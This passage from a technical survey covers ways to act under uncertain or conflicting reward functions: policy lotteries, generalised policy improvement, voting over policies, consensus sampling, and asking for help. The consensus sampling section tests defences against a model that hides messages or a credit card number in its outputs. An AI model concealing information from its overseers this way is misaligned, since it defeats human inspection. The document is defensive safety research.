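where the designer sets λ between 0 and 1. In the original example, let the worst cases be the worse half of the probability, which is whichever reward gives the lower value. The three policies then score 7λ, 4 + 0.5λ and 3 + 3.5λ. Without lotteries, the agent picks B if λ is below 1/3, C if it is between 1/3 and 6/7, and A if it is higher. Earlier work by Xu and Mannor likewise computed the full range of efficient compromises between a policy's performance under the expected rewards and under the worst ones.

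Brown and colleagues first tested BROIL on a factory that must decide when to replace machine parts. Neglecting an old machine is usually cheap but occasionally very expensive. The policy optimized for the average reward never replaced anything. The most cautious policy always replaced parts in the oldest machines and sometimes in younger ones. Intermediate settings gave up a little average value for a large improvement in the worst 1% of cases.

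In a second test, one demonstration crossed a grid using only white cells, which left the penalty for red cells uncertain. LPAL, a maximin method, always avoided red cells, but it also tried to match the demonstrator's feature totals, so it moved erratically and was slow to finish. A version of BROIL that measures value relative to the demonstrator did better than LPAL on average and in the worst cases. However, the comparison favours BROIL because the methods were scored on the 2,000 sampled rewards that BROIL had planned with. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) explains that measuring value this way lets the agent imitate the demonstrator where it is uncertain about the reward and still do better than the demonstrator where it is confident.

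BROIL still needs a prior, because it uses a posterior to determine which cases are the worst and how likely they are. But it can give some protection even when the posterior is overconfident, as cautious planning did in the grid tests by Bajgar and colleagues.

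## The case for combining policies instead of rewards

Averaging the candidate rewards requires a common scale, which an optimal expert's demonstrations do not determine. Combining policies avoids this problem because rescaling a candidate reward does not change its best policy. The learner may also have only policies to work with. For example, a firm might own several trained controllers but have no record of the rewards used to train them, and a learner that imitates several experts gets policies directly.

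The guarantee for close rewards still holds if the agent draws one policy at the start and keeps it, but switching policies from state to state can multiply the possible loss by the effective horizon.

### Drawing one policy and keeping it

Suppose a lottery over policies picks πᵢ, an optimal policy for candidate i, with probability pᵢ. The learner follows whichever policy it draws forever, so the lottery's value under the true reward is Σᵢ pᵢ V(πᵢ). Because the probabilities add up to 1, its loss is

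V(π\*) − Σᵢ pᵢ V(πᵢ) = Σᵢ pᵢ (V(π\*) − V(πᵢ)),

which is the weighted average of the members' losses. If every candidate is within ε of the true reward, each member loses at most 2ε/(1−γ), and so does the lottery.

A lottery also limits the expected loss when only one candidate reward is right. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the true reward has probability w, the learner draws an optimal policy with probability w and otherwise loses at most 1/(1−γ). Its expected loss is therefore at most (1−w)/(1−γ). The table compares this limit with the limit for averaging, both as shares of the largest possible loss.

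| Probability of the true reward | Limit for the lottery | Limit for averaging |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10% | 11% |
| 0.6 | 40% | 67% |
| 0.4 | 60% | 100% |

Unlike in averaging, the true reward keeps some influence in a lottery even when its weight is below one half.

However, a lottery over policies can never have a lower expected loss than the best policy in it. If the robot draws its policy with the probabilities it gives to rewards A and B, its expected loss is 0.6 × 3.2 + 0.4 × 4.2 = 3.6, while planning on the average reward loses only 3.2. A robot that trusts its probabilities and reward scales should therefore average the rewards. The lottery is also risky, because when the true reward has a probability of 0.4, the robot has a 0.6 chance of carrying out a false candidate's policy in full.

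### Switching policies from state to state

An agent moves left or right along a corridor of four cells, L–x–y–R. It starts at x and stays at either end once it gets there. The true reward is 0.5 per step at either end and 0 at x and y. Candidate 1 gives 0.503 at L and 0.497 at R, and candidate 2 gives the reverse, so both are within 0.003 of the true reward. The discount factor is 0.99.

Under candidate 1, going left is best everywhere. Even from y, which is two steps from L and only one from R, going left is worth 0.99² × 50.3, or about 49.3, while going right is worth 0.99 × 49.7, or about 49.2. By symmetry, going right is best everywhere under candidate 2.

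| Policy | Path from x | True value | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate 1's | L | 49.5 | 0 |
| Candidate 2's | y, then R | 49.005 | 0.495 |
| Candidate 2's at x, candidate 1's at y | y, x, y, x, … | 0 | 49.5 |

Either policy alone loses at most 2ε/(1−γ) = 0.6. The combined policy takes every action from one of these two policies, but it never reaches an end, so it loses all the available value.

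The performance difference lemma explains how this can happen. Let V\*(s) be the best achievable true value from state s. The cost of choosing action a there once is V\*(s) − Q\*(s,a), where Q\* is the optimal action value. The lemma shows that the loss of any policy μ is the discounted sum of these costs along the path that μ itself takes:

V(π\*) − V(μ) = Σₜ γᵗ E[V\*(sₜ) − Q\*(sₜ,aₜ)].

To prove it, replace Q\*(sₜ,aₜ) with the expected reward at step t plus γV\*(sₜ₊₁). Each term is then V\*(sₜ) − γV\*(sₜ₊₁) minus the reward. In the discounted sum, neighbouring V\* terms cancel, leaving V\* at the starting state minus the total discounted reward that μ collects. *Semiparametric Off-Policy Inference for Optimal Policy Values under Possible Non-Uniqueness* (2025) proves the same identity for any two policies, and *Policy Optimization via Adv2* (2023) names a 2002 paper by Sham Kakade and John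 Langford as one of the first to state it.

Now let μ take its action in each state from one of the policies πᵢ, and suppose each πᵢ is optimal for its candidate from every state. Taking πᵢ's action once and then acting optimally is at least as good as following πᵢ forever, which loses at most 2ε/(1−γ). Each choice therefore costs at most 2ε/(1−γ). The discount weights add up to 1/(1−γ), so the total loss is at most

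2ε/(1−γ)².

The guarantee for a single policy covers the agent's whole future only if the agent keeps following that policy. An agent that keeps switching can incur nearly the same loss again at every step. In the corridor, each wrong turn adds a loss of 0.495, and the discounted sum over all steps is 49.5, below the bound of 60.

The bound 2ε/(1−γ)² was far too pessimistic when errors in the value function were used in place of errors in the reward. Here the loss can nearly reach the bound, so the extra factor of 1/(1−γ) is necessary. The corridor trap works whenever the candidates' error exceeds 0.5(1−γ)/(1+γ), about 0.0025 in this case. Just above that threshold, the bound is slightly over 50, and the loss of 49.5 is more than 98% of it. This percentage approaches 100% as γ approaches 1, so no constant below 2 would give a valid bound for all discount factors. The bound is useful only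 if ε is below (1−γ)/2, because otherwise it exceeds the largest possible loss.

State-by-state randomisation can still be safe if the learner chooses the probabilities correctly. A lottery's occupancy measure is the weighted average of its members' occupancy measures, dᵢ. A single policy has the same occupancy, and therefore the same value, if it takes action a in state s with probability

Σᵢ pᵢ dᵢ(s,a) / Σₐ′ Σᵢ pᵢ dᵢ(s,a′).

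This formula gives more weight in each state to the policies that visit it more. For an even lottery in the corridor, the equivalent policy tosses a coin at x but always goes right at y, because only candidate 2's policy reaches y. It never turns back and loses 0.2475 on average, while a learner that tosses a fresh coin in every state loses about 0.49.

### Scoring every policy under one reward

The corridor policy fails because it combines actions recommended under two rewards that favour different destinations. Generalised policy improvement avoids this by evaluating every policy under a single common reward. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016) developed it in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* for agents that must reuse old skills when the reward changes. Let Qᵢ(s,a) be the value, under the common reward, of taking action a in state s and then following policy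 πᵢ. In each state s, the new policy takes the action a with the highest Qᵢ(s,a) across all the policies πᵢ.

The new policy is at least as good as every member, from every state, under the common reward. Suppose the agent takes the new policy's action once and then follows the member that gave that action its score. This is at least as good as following any member from the start, because each member's own next action was among the options. The same argument applies at the next state, so the agent can delay switching to a member by one more step without doing worse. If it delays the switch indefinitely, it follows the new policy at every step.

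In the corridor, the average of the two candidate rewards is 0.5 at each end, which happens to be the true reward. Going left from x scores 49.5 and going right scores at most 49.005, and from y the scores are reversed. The new policy therefore goes to the nearer end from either cell and loses nothing, although each member policy goes to the farther end from one of them.

The loss under the true reward depends on how close the common reward is. Barreto, Borsa and colleagues (2018), in *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement*, proved that it is at most

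(2/(1−γ)) × (D₁ + D₂ + ε_Q),

where D₁ is the sup-norm distance from the true reward to the common one, D₂ is the distance from the common reward to the nearest candidate, and ε_Q is the largest error in the scores. If the common reward is itself a candidate, D₂ is zero, and with exact scores the limit is again 2ε/(1−γ). But that candidate's own optimal policy is then in the pool. No other policy can score higher, so combining adds nothing.

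An agent that can plan on the common reward from scratch also does not need the other policies, since its loss is then at most 2D₁/(1−γ). The method is useful when planning takes a lot of computation and scoring policies takes little. Barreto and colleagues reduce the computation for scoring by writing rewards as weighted sums of features and storing the discounted feature totals that each policy collects after each action. Scoring a policy under a new reward then only requires multiplying these totals by the new weights.

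Barreto and colleagues showed in the later work that the candidate rewards can serve as the features. A learner can store the value of each policy under each candidate reward. If its probabilities for the candidates change, it can recompute each policy's score by averaging the stored values with the new probabilities as weights.

The earlier work tested the idea in a simulated building with four rooms, where an agent collected objects on the way to a goal. The rewards for three classes of object changed every 20,000 steps, over 250 tasks. The agent's average return was more than twice that of another method that also reused old policies, which did about twice as well as learning from scratch. The later work used a three-dimensional room that the agent saw through its own camera. Recombining old policies worked as well as continuing to learn a policy for a new task when that task had only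 positive rewards, but the policy learned for it eventually did better when the task had negative rewards.

Errors in the scores can make the agent cycle again. If the estimates for the corridor are 0.25 too low for heading to the nearer end and 0.25 too high for turning away from it, the agent turns away in both cells and again loses 49.5. Each error is about half a percent of the score, and the upper bound on the loss, 2ε_Q/(1−γ), is 50. *Oracle-Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Max Value Ensembles* (2024) describes a similar problem for agents that follow, in each state, the policy with the highest value there. With exact values, such an agent can do much better than the best of its policies, but with approximate values it can fall far short of that.

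Generalised policy improvement also removes the original reason for combining policies, because it needs a common reward, which requires putting the candidate rewards on a common scale. Scoring each policy with its own candidate reward would not help, since doubling that reward would double the policy's scores.

### Several teachers with one reward in mind

The policies often come from several people rather than from several guesses about one person's reward. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning From Like-Minded Teachers*, Noothigattu, Yan and Procaccia assume that each teacher acts optimally for a slightly distorted version of the same underlying reward. Each reward is a weighted sum of d features, which lie between −1 and 1, and each teacher's weights are the true weights plus independent noise.

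Their benchmark is a lottery that gives every teacher's policy an equal chance. They proved that if the noise in each of the d weights is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, the expected loss grows at most in proportion to dσ. The lottery argument gives the same result. A teacher's reward error at any state-action pair is at most the sum of the absolute errors in the weights, which averages about 0.8dσ. Each teacher's expected loss is therefore at most 1.6dσ/(1−γ), and the same bound holds for the lottery because its expected loss is the average of the teachers' expected losses.

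Instead of running the lottery, the learner can use Abbeel and Ng's algorithm or another widely used method to find a policy whose feature totals match the average of the demonstrations. Since value is linear in those totals, this policy is worth nearly as much as the lottery. The theorem may require many teachers, however. With ten features, γ = 0.9, 95% confidence and a permitted error of 1 (the highest possible value is about 32), the formula gives about 266,000 teachers, each observed for 44 steps. Noothigattu and colleagues point out that an earlier project on ethical dilemmas collected data from 1.3 million people.

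Adding more teachers does not remove the remaining loss. Noothigattu and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, no algorithm can beat the lottery even with unlimited data. Their example has one state and three actions. One action is moderately good on two features, and each of the others is very good on one feature and slightly bad on the other. The first action is best under the true weights, but the values are chosen so that noise makes each action the favourite of exactly a third of the teachers. Adding two more features creates a second possible set of true weights with a different best action and the same three-way split, so an algorithm cannot distinguish the two cases however many teachers it observes.

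This is a worst case, and the learner can sometimes do better. For problems with a single state, Noothigattu and colleagues fit the weights that best explain how often teachers choose each action. With Gaussian noise and enough features, which the method requires, it finds the best action whenever the teachers' choices are enough to identify it. In simulations with 500 teachers, it found the best action in every run over a range of settings where that action was unpopular, while choosing the most popular action almost always failed. Noothigattu and colleagues know of no comparable method for problems with many states.

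### Voting when people really disagree

Like-minded teachers in effect provide several noisy measurements of one reward, so the learner only needs to be accurate. If there is a 60% chance that one person wants a and a 40% chance that they want b, with equal stakes, choosing a is best. Giving b a share gains nothing, because there is no second person to be fair to. But if 60 people want a and 40 want b, all 100 have to live with the outcome, and the 40 have a claim to be taken into account.

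*Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) deals with the second situation. It uses voting instead of adding up people's rewards, because the sum depends on how each person's reward is scaled, while voting needs only each person's ranking of the policies. The number of deterministic policies grows exponentially with the number of states, which makes listing them all impractical, so the paper measures a policy's rank by volume instead of by counting policies.

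A policy's rank for a person is the share of the volume of the polytope of occupancy measures that is worse for that person than the policy. The worse points lie on one side of a flat cut through the policy's point. A rank of 0.8 means the person would prefer the policy to a randomly drawn point 80% of the time. Multiplying the person's reward by a positive number or adding a constant leaves every rank unchanged.

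Several voting rules carry over directly:

- **Borda count** chooses the policy with the highest total rank, so it resembles averaging with ranks in place of rewards.
- **Quantile fairness** maximises the lowest rank, as maximin does for values.
- **Approval voting** counts the people for whom the policy's rank is above a threshold such as 0.9. With a threshold of 1, people approve only of their own optimal policies, which is plurality voting.
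- **The proportional veto core** lets any group with x% of the people rule out x% of the policies. To find a policy in it, each of n people in turn removes the worst part of what remains, worth about 1/n of the original volume.

Quantile fairness guarantees that some policy has a rank of at least 1/e, about 37%, for everyone, however many people there are and however much they disagree. The proof uses the polytope's centroid, its centre of mass. Branko Grünbaum proved that any flat cut through the centroid of a convex body leaves at least 1/e of the volume on each side. So everyone prefers the centroid to at least 1/e of policies, and the best compromise may be much better.

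No higher guarantee is possible in general. Suppose a single state has three actions, and each of three people objects to a different one. Every policy takes some action at least a third of the time, and the person who objects to that action can prefer the policy to at most (2/3)² = 4/9 of other policies. With more people and actions, this share falls towards 1/e.

The rules differ in how hard they are to compute. Given a way to estimate volumes, an algorithm can efficiently find policies in the veto core and the fairest policies by quantile. Plurality is hard even to approximate, and approval voting is NP-hard for thresholds above 7/8. Alamdari and colleagues solved both in practice with standard optimisation software.

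They tested the rules on five warehouses and an inspector who could visit only one per step. An unvisited warehouse could go from normal to risky, and then have an incident. Each simulated person cared about certain warehouses, and the size of the penalties varied randomly between people. The table gives results averaged over ten random instances, with each person's return scaled from 0 to 1. The first column has five people who each care about one warehouse, and the other columns have ten people who each care about a random set. The Gini index is 0 when everyone does equally well, and Nash welfare is the geometric mean of the returns.

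| Rule | Gini index, 5 people | Gini index, 10 people | Nash welfare, 10 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest total reward | 0.439 | 0.202 | 0.574 |
| Highest minimum reward | 0.286 | 0.213 | 0.466 |
| Approval, threshold 0.9 | 0.079 | 0.126 | 0.675 |
| Borda count | 0.023 | 0.103 | 0.680 |
| Quantile fairness | 0.019 | 0.063 | 0.647 |

Maximising the total almost ignored one person. Plurality, which the table omits, served one randomly favoured person and ignored nearly everyone else. The comparison puts the first two rules at a disadvantage because they used the randomly scaled penalties, while the scores used equal scales. Rescaling everyone's returns before adding them would have been a fairer test.

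Ranking policies by volume removes the dependence on reward scales but makes the result depend on how the designer describes the environment. Suppose there is one state with two actions, a and b, and one person wants a while another wants b. The fairest policy by quantile takes each action half the time. If the designer lists b as two actions with identical effects, policies that favour b fill more of the polytope, and the fairest policy takes a only 29% of the time. The uniform prior over rewards had a similar flaw.

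These rules also need information about people's rewards that their policies don't reveal. If there are three actions and a person always picks the first, the rewards could be (1, 0.99, 0) or (1, 0, 0.99), which rank the other two actions in opposite orders. Alamdari and colleagues assume that inverse reinforcement learning has recovered each person's reward accurately up to scale and shift, but optimal behaviour does not determine a reward that precisely. Plurality needs only each person's optimal policies, but it was the least fair of the voting rules they tested.

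### Priorities that shift with the evidence

People can also disagree about facts, and this changes what a good compromise looks like. In *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017), a robot divides a cake between Alice and Bob. Half a cake is worth 20 to either of them and a whole cake 30, whatever its colour. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. If the robot always splits the cake in half, each expects a value of 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer the second policy.

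No robot that gives fixed weights to Alice's and Bob's values can match this. With equal weights it always splits the cake, and with very unequal weights it always favours the same person. Critch and Russell proved that a policy is Pareto-optimal, meaning that nobody can do better without someone else doing worse, exactly when at every step it maximises

w₁ P₁(observations) E₁ + w₂ P₂(observations) E₂

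for some starting weights w₁ and w₂. Here P₁ is the probability that the first person's beliefs gave to what the robot has seen so far, and E₁ is the value that person would expect from the robot's next action. After the robot sees a red cake, equal starting weights become 0.9 for Alice and 0.1 for Bob. Giving Alice everything then scores 27, and splitting scores 20.

The proof uses the fact that the robot can choose a policy by lottery, which makes the pairs of values it can offer Alice and Bob a convex set. Every point on the outer edge of that set is best for some pair of weights. If Alice and Bob have the same beliefs, the probabilities cancel and the weights stay fixed, which is a well-known result of the economist John Harsanyi.

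Harsanyi's result also makes combining policies look more like combining rewards. Alamdari and colleagues design their voting rules to return Pareto-optimal policies. When everyone agrees on the transitions, each of those policies is therefore optimal for some weighted sum of the rewards, though other policies may tie with it. Voting is a way to choose the weights without directly comparing the rewards' scales.

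For one person with an uncertain reward, shifting the weights is Bayesian updating. If each candidate reward comes with its own predictions, observations that fit a candidate's predictions make it more probable. For several people, shifting the weights works like settling a bet, and a person who predicts badly loses influence over decisions that still affect them. Bob, for example, still wants cake as much as he did before the robot saw it. Critch and Russell note that such an agreement succeeds only if the parties remain willing to honour it afterwards. They also assume that Alice and Bob know each other's beliefs at the outset and still disagree.

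### Offering a short list of policies

We could also prepare a few good compromise policies and let the people responsible choose among them. Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier*, build such a set of policies for a family of welfare functions called p-means. Welfare is the average of everyone's returns when p = 1 and their geometric mean when p = 0, and it approaches the lowest return as p falls towards minus infinity. If the returns instead come from equally likely candidates for one person's reward, the family ranges from averaging over the candidates to maximin.

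A portfolio is α-approximate if, for every p up to 1, at least one of its policies achieves a share α of the best possible welfare. The algorithm starts with a very low p and finds the best policy for it. It then searches for a higher p at which that policy still achieves the required share, finds the best policy there, and continues until it reaches 1. A p-mean never decreases as p rises, so checking the two ends of an interval covers every p in between. The number of policies grows only with the logarithm of the ratio of the largest reward to the smallest, divided by ln(1/α).

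In the experiments, a few policies were enough. One test used data from an Indian health programme that chooses which mothers receive calls from health workers.

| Task | Policies in the portfolio | Lowest share of the best welfare | Same number of policies, with p chosen at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health programme | 2 | 0.982 | 0.941 |
| Health programme | 7 | 1.000 | 0.953 |
| Disaster relief | 4 | 0.998 | 0.888 |
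| Taxi routes | 3 | 0.97 | 0.65 |
| Taxi routes | 8 | 0.87 | 0.67 |

The larger taxi portfolio did worse than the smaller one, which Kim and colleagues attribute to randomness in the learning algorithm. Finding the seven health policies required solving 69 planning problems, but a quicker method solved only seven and still reached 0.990. All three tests chose from a fixed set of already trained policies, so they do not show how hard it would be to build a portfolio from scratch. Planning for one welfare function can be much easier when the transitions are known. *Welfarist Control Design* (2026) turns this planning problem into a convex program over occupancy measures if the social cost is convex.

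A portfolio still needs comparable rewards. All rewards must be positive, and adding a constant to one person's reward can change the best policy for the geometric mean. Multiplying that reward by a positive number leaves the geometric mean's best policy unchanged, but can change the best policy for every other p in the family.

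## The case for acting only where candidates agree

The rules so far always produce a policy, even when the candidate rewards favor opposite actions. A more cautious learner acts when its plausible models agree, and otherwise abstains, asks for help or does something that keeps its options open. In the four-cell corridor, where one candidate favors going left from every cell and the other favors going right, this learner would stop at x and ask for help instead of pacing back and forth.

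If an action is optimal under every candidate reward, and the true reward is one of them, taking that action loses no value. By the performance difference lemma, an agent that takes only such actions, and waits when there are none, loses value only by waiting. Candidates rarely agree fully, so the more useful results deal with partial agreement.

### Consensus sampling

*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) treats agreement as a problem of combining probability distributions. Each of k models gives a distribution over possible outputs, such as images, programs or plans. A model's risk is the probability that it produces an unsafe output. At least s of the models have a low risk, but nobody knows which, and inspecting an output may not reveal the harm. For example, a long program can hide a security flaw.

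A plain mixture, which picks a model at random and uses its output, gives little protection. If one model in three always produces unsafe outputs, the mixture is unsafe a third of the time, however safe the other two are. Consensus sampling adds a test:

1. Pick a model at random and draw an output y from it.
2. Compute the probability that each of the k models gives to y. Accept y with a probability equal to the average of the s smallest of these numbers divided by the average of all k.
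3. After a rejection, start again. After R rejections, abstain.

An output that only one model is likely to produce has a low ratio and rarely passes.

The proof of the guarantee is short. Let f(y) be the average of all k probabilities and g(y) the average of the s smallest. A round draws y with probability f(y) and accepts it with probability g(y)/f(y), so it outputs y with probability g(y). Let Z be the sum of g(y) over all outputs, which is the chance that a round outputs anything. The algorithm abstains only if every round fails, which has probability

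(1−Z)ᴿ.

Now let U be the set of unsafe outputs, and let S be the s models with the lowest risk. For every output, the average of the s smallest probabilities is at most the average over the models in S. Hence

Σ₍y∈U₎ g(y) ≤ (1/s) Σ₍i∈S₎ pᵢ(U),

where pᵢ(U) is the risk of model i. A single round is therefore no riskier than the average of the s safest models. With at most R rounds, the total risk is at most R times that average.

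If R is 10, the s safest models have an average risk of 0.0001 and Z is 0.5, the risk is at most 0.001 and the algorithm abstains about 0.1% of the time. This limit on the risk is loose here because later rounds happen only if earlier ones fail. The exact multiplier on the average risk is not R but (1−(1−Z)ᴿ)/Z, or about 2, so the risk is at most 0.0002.

An example with three models and s = 2 shows how the test works.

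| Output | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Plain mixture | Average of the two smallest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe output A | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.37 | 0.25 |
| Safe output B | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Unsafe output | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.33 | 0 |

Consensus sampling never returns the unsafe output, and because Z is 0.45, it abstains only 0.25% of the time after ten rounds. The overlap between the two safe models, meaning the total probability they place on the same outputs, is 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9. Kalai and colleagues proved that if more than half of the models are safe, Z is at least the safe models' overlap divided by s. In this example, that lower bound is 0.45, which equals Z. They also proved that no other method offers a better trade-off between abstention and worst-case risk.

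The same proof works for any bounded, non-negative loss, so it also covers the loss from acting on a learned reward. Suppose s of the k candidates' policies each lose at most 2ε/(1−γ) under the true reward, and the learner can discard a plan before acting on it. If abstaining counts as no loss, the expected loss from the plans it carries out is at most 2Rε/(1−γ). But an optimal policy often proposes one plan with certainty, and two such policies overlap only if they propose the same plan. The sampler then abstains unless at least k−s+1 of the plans are the same.

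### Experiments with consensus sampling

Kalai and colleagues first tested consensus sampling on strings of 64 bits. One safe source produced 0 and 1 with equal probability, the other produced 1 slightly more often than 0, and an unsafe source hid a message in some of the bits. Consensus sampling suppressed longer messages more strongly. It cannot suppress a one-bit message much, because the first safe source produces the same bit half the time.

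The second test used an image model, Janus-Pro-7B, and 30 prompts. Two sources were ordinary samples from the model, and the third hid a fictitious credit card number in images that looked normal. The last column gives the abstention rate that the formula predicts. Z is one half here because the two safe sources were the same model.

| Method | Images with a hidden number | Abstentions | Predicted abstentions |
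|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mixture | 33% | 0% | 0% |
| Consensus sampling, R = 1 | 0% | 37% | 50% |
| Consensus sampling, R = 2 | 0% | 23% | 25% |
| Consensus sampling, R = 3 | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| Consensus sampling, R = 4 | 0% | 0% | 6% |

The results fit the theory, given the small number of prompts, but the test was easy. The safe sources overlapped completely, and the unsafe source assigned probability 1 to its own image and 0 to everything else. Kalai and colleagues describe the test as a sanity check.

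The main limit is that sound models may overlap very little. Two language models can give equally good answers and still be unlikely to produce each other's exact words, especially in a long answer. In *Defense via Consensus*, Narang, Tajdini and colleagues (2026) trained two models to end every answer with a joke but gave each a different opening. Consensus sampling abstained on every request. Their method instead compares the models one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, keeps the probability that they share and rescales it to add up to 1. A new model trained on the resulting answers kept the joke 94% of the time and never used either opening.

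Rescaling at every token weakens the guarantee, much as switching policies from state to state does. Each rescaling can multiply a token's probability by up to one over the overlap, and these factors compound. With an overlap of 0.9 at each of 50 tokens, an unsafe answer could become 194 times as likely as under a safe model. Kalai and colleagues suggest short or tightly constrained outputs, such as yes-or-no decisions, where overlap is easier to obtain.

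### Asking when the plausible models disagree

An agent that can ask for help can do so instead of abstaining. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes an agent that imitates a demonstrator in a world that never resets. The agent keeps a posterior over models of the demonstrator and ranks them by probability. A model belongs to the top set if its probability is at least α times the combined probability of itself and every model ranked above it. The agent takes each action with the lowest probability that any model in the top set assigns to it. With the remaining probability, it asks the demonstrator to choose.

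Suppose one top model assigns probability 0.7 to left and 0.3 to right, while another assigns 0.4 to left and 0.6 to right. The agent goes left with probability 0.4, right with probability 0.3, and asks with probability 0.3. This is the same as one round of consensus sampling with s = 1, except that the agent asks instead of abstaining.

The method needs the true demonstrator to be among the models (realizability). If its prior probability is w, it stays in the top set forever with probability at least 1 − α/w. As long as it does, the agent never chooses an action by itself with a higher probability than the demonstrator would. Asking also becomes rarer over time. If θₜ is the probability of asking at step t and there are k actions, then

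E[Σₜ θₜ³] ≤ k(24/w + 12)/α³.

The sum could not stay finite if the agent kept asking at a constant rate.

These constants are enormous. With four actions, w = 0.01 and α = 0.0001, the true demonstrator stays in the top set with 99% probability, but the bound still allows about 77 quadrillion steps on which the agent asks with probability at least one half. The agent asked far less often in a simulation where it recommended restaurants to three clients, starting with about half a million models of the demonstrator. It asked about 487 times in 32,768 steps, or on roughly 4% of the approximately 12,300 steps when a client needed a recommendation. No client quit in any of the 20 runs.

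Cohen and colleagues also proved that an event that is very unlikely under the demonstrator stays unlikely under the agent. The agent can still make such an event more likely than the demonstrator would, because an action may come either from the agent or from the demonstrator it asks. In the example above, if the first model is correct, the total probability of going right is 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.39, compared with the demonstrator's 0.3. Such increases compound over time. With the same constants and 1,000 steps, the bound is useful only for events to which the demonstrator gives a probability below about e^(−21,000,000). The theorem shows that safe imitation is possible in principle, but the bound is too weak for a designer to rely on.

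*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) applies a similar idea to predictions of harm. If the true theory of the world has enough prior probability, then with high probability the true chance of harm is no greater than the highest estimate among the theories that remain plausible. An agent could refuse any action for which that estimate is too high.

An agent needs some form of help when mistakes are permanent. Suppose one of two untried actions leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. An agent that learns only by trying cannot tell which is which, so no rule for combining its candidates can guarantee a good outcome. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, proved that even with a mentor, an agent that asks for help less and less often is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case.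 Such an agent can avoid catastrophe almost as well as the mentor if the mentor's policy comes from a class that is learnable in the usual sense and an action that is safe in one situation is nearly as safe in similar ones.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extended this result from avoiding catastrophe to collecting reward, in MDPs with infinitely many states. Over T steps, the agent's total reward falls short of the mentor's by at most an amount that grows like T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. The average shortfall per step therefore tends to zero, but the bound on it shrinks slowly. With ten dimensions, halving that bound takes about four million times as many steps. Unlike Cohen and colleagues' method, this one doesn't require a prior over models.

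### What an answer is worth

An agent that will learn nothing more about its reward acts as though the average of its candidate rewards were certain. This no longer holds when the agent can ask about the reward. Suppose a kitchen robot has enough flour for one dish. It gives a probability of 0.6 to a reward of 10 for cake and 0 for toast, and 0.4 to the reverse. On the first step it can cook either dish, or ask which one its owner wants, which subtracts 1 from its total reward. If it asks, it cooks on the second step, where the reward is multiplied by a discount factor of 0.9.

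| Plan | Value for the uncertain robot | Value for a robot certain of the average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Make cake now | 6 | 6 |
| Make toast now | 4 | 4 |
| Ask, then cook | −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8 | −1 + 0.9 × 6 = 4.4 |

The uncertain robot asks, while the other makes cake at once because the answer could not change what it does. Both robots maximise expected value. The uncertain robot would stop asking only if the probability of one dish rose above 0.8.

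In general, a free, immediate and perfect answer is worth

Σᵢ wᵢ Vᵢ\* − max_π Σᵢ wᵢ Vᵢ(π),

which is the expected loss of the policy that is best for the average reward. For the cleaning robot that is unsure whether the kitchen or the hall matters, this was 3.2. It would gain by asking at any cost below that. The formula also shows when asking cannot help much. If no two candidates differ by more than ε at any state-action pair, the average is within ε of each of them, so the answer is worth at most 2ε/(1−γ).

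### Knowing where the reward is unreliable

A robot can ask useful questions only if it recognises what it doesn't know. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats the reward a designer writes and tests in a few training environments as evidence about what the designer wants, not as its definition. It assumes that the designer is more likely to write a reward if the behaviour it produces in training has a high true value, with probability proportional to exp(β × that value), where a larger β means a more competent designer. Any true reward that gives the training behaviour a high value therefore remains plausible. If the training maps contain no lava, the designer's reward gives the robot no information about whether lava is harmful.

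"Inverse Reward Design" tested this on grids of dirt and grass, adding lava only after training. The robot planned for the worst of several rewards sampled from its posterior. When it had a sensor reading for each type of terrain, it reliably avoided lava, while a robot that took the designer's reward literally often drove into it. Avoiding lava was much harder when the robot relied on a classifier trained only on the original terrains, because the classifier could mistake lava for the target.

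Their appendix shows that worst-case planning depends on a reference point. Suppose the robot chooses between a new action and a default, and measures rewards so that the default is worth zero under every candidate. A maximin robot then takes the new action only if all the candidates agree in ranking it above the default. Otherwise, it takes the default. In their tests, the best reference point was the robot's average behaviour in training, but they expect the right choice to depend on the situation.

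Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their robot would avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold as readily as lava. They expect that asking the designer follow-up questions will be key to solving this problem.

### Keeping options open when sources conflict

Conflicting evidence can also make a learner too confident. Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021), in *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, give the example of Alice, who says she wants avocado toast but almost always eats cake. Inferring her reward from her words and then from her choices may produce two confident estimates that disagree, in which case at least one rests on a wrong assumption. Multiplying the two likelihoods, as Bayes' rule prescribes for independent evidence, can then give most of the probability to a reward that neither source supports. Krasheninnikov and colleagues prefer that the learner fall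 back on a broad distribution over rewards and learn more before doing anything irreversible.

The MIRD method simulates a set of behaviour in which a random share comes from an agent with the first reward and the rest from an agent with the second. It then uses inverse reinforcement learning to find one reward that explains the whole set. Repeating this with different shares gives a distribution over rewards. Each of these rewards leads to behaviour whose feature totals are a weighted average of the totals for the two original rewards. Since value is linear in those totals, following any of these rewards does at least as well as following the worse of the two originals. Choosing at random between the two original policies gives the same guarantee.

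The distribution is then used by a planner that chooses actions according to

(expected value of the action) − λ × (expected drop in the value still achievable).

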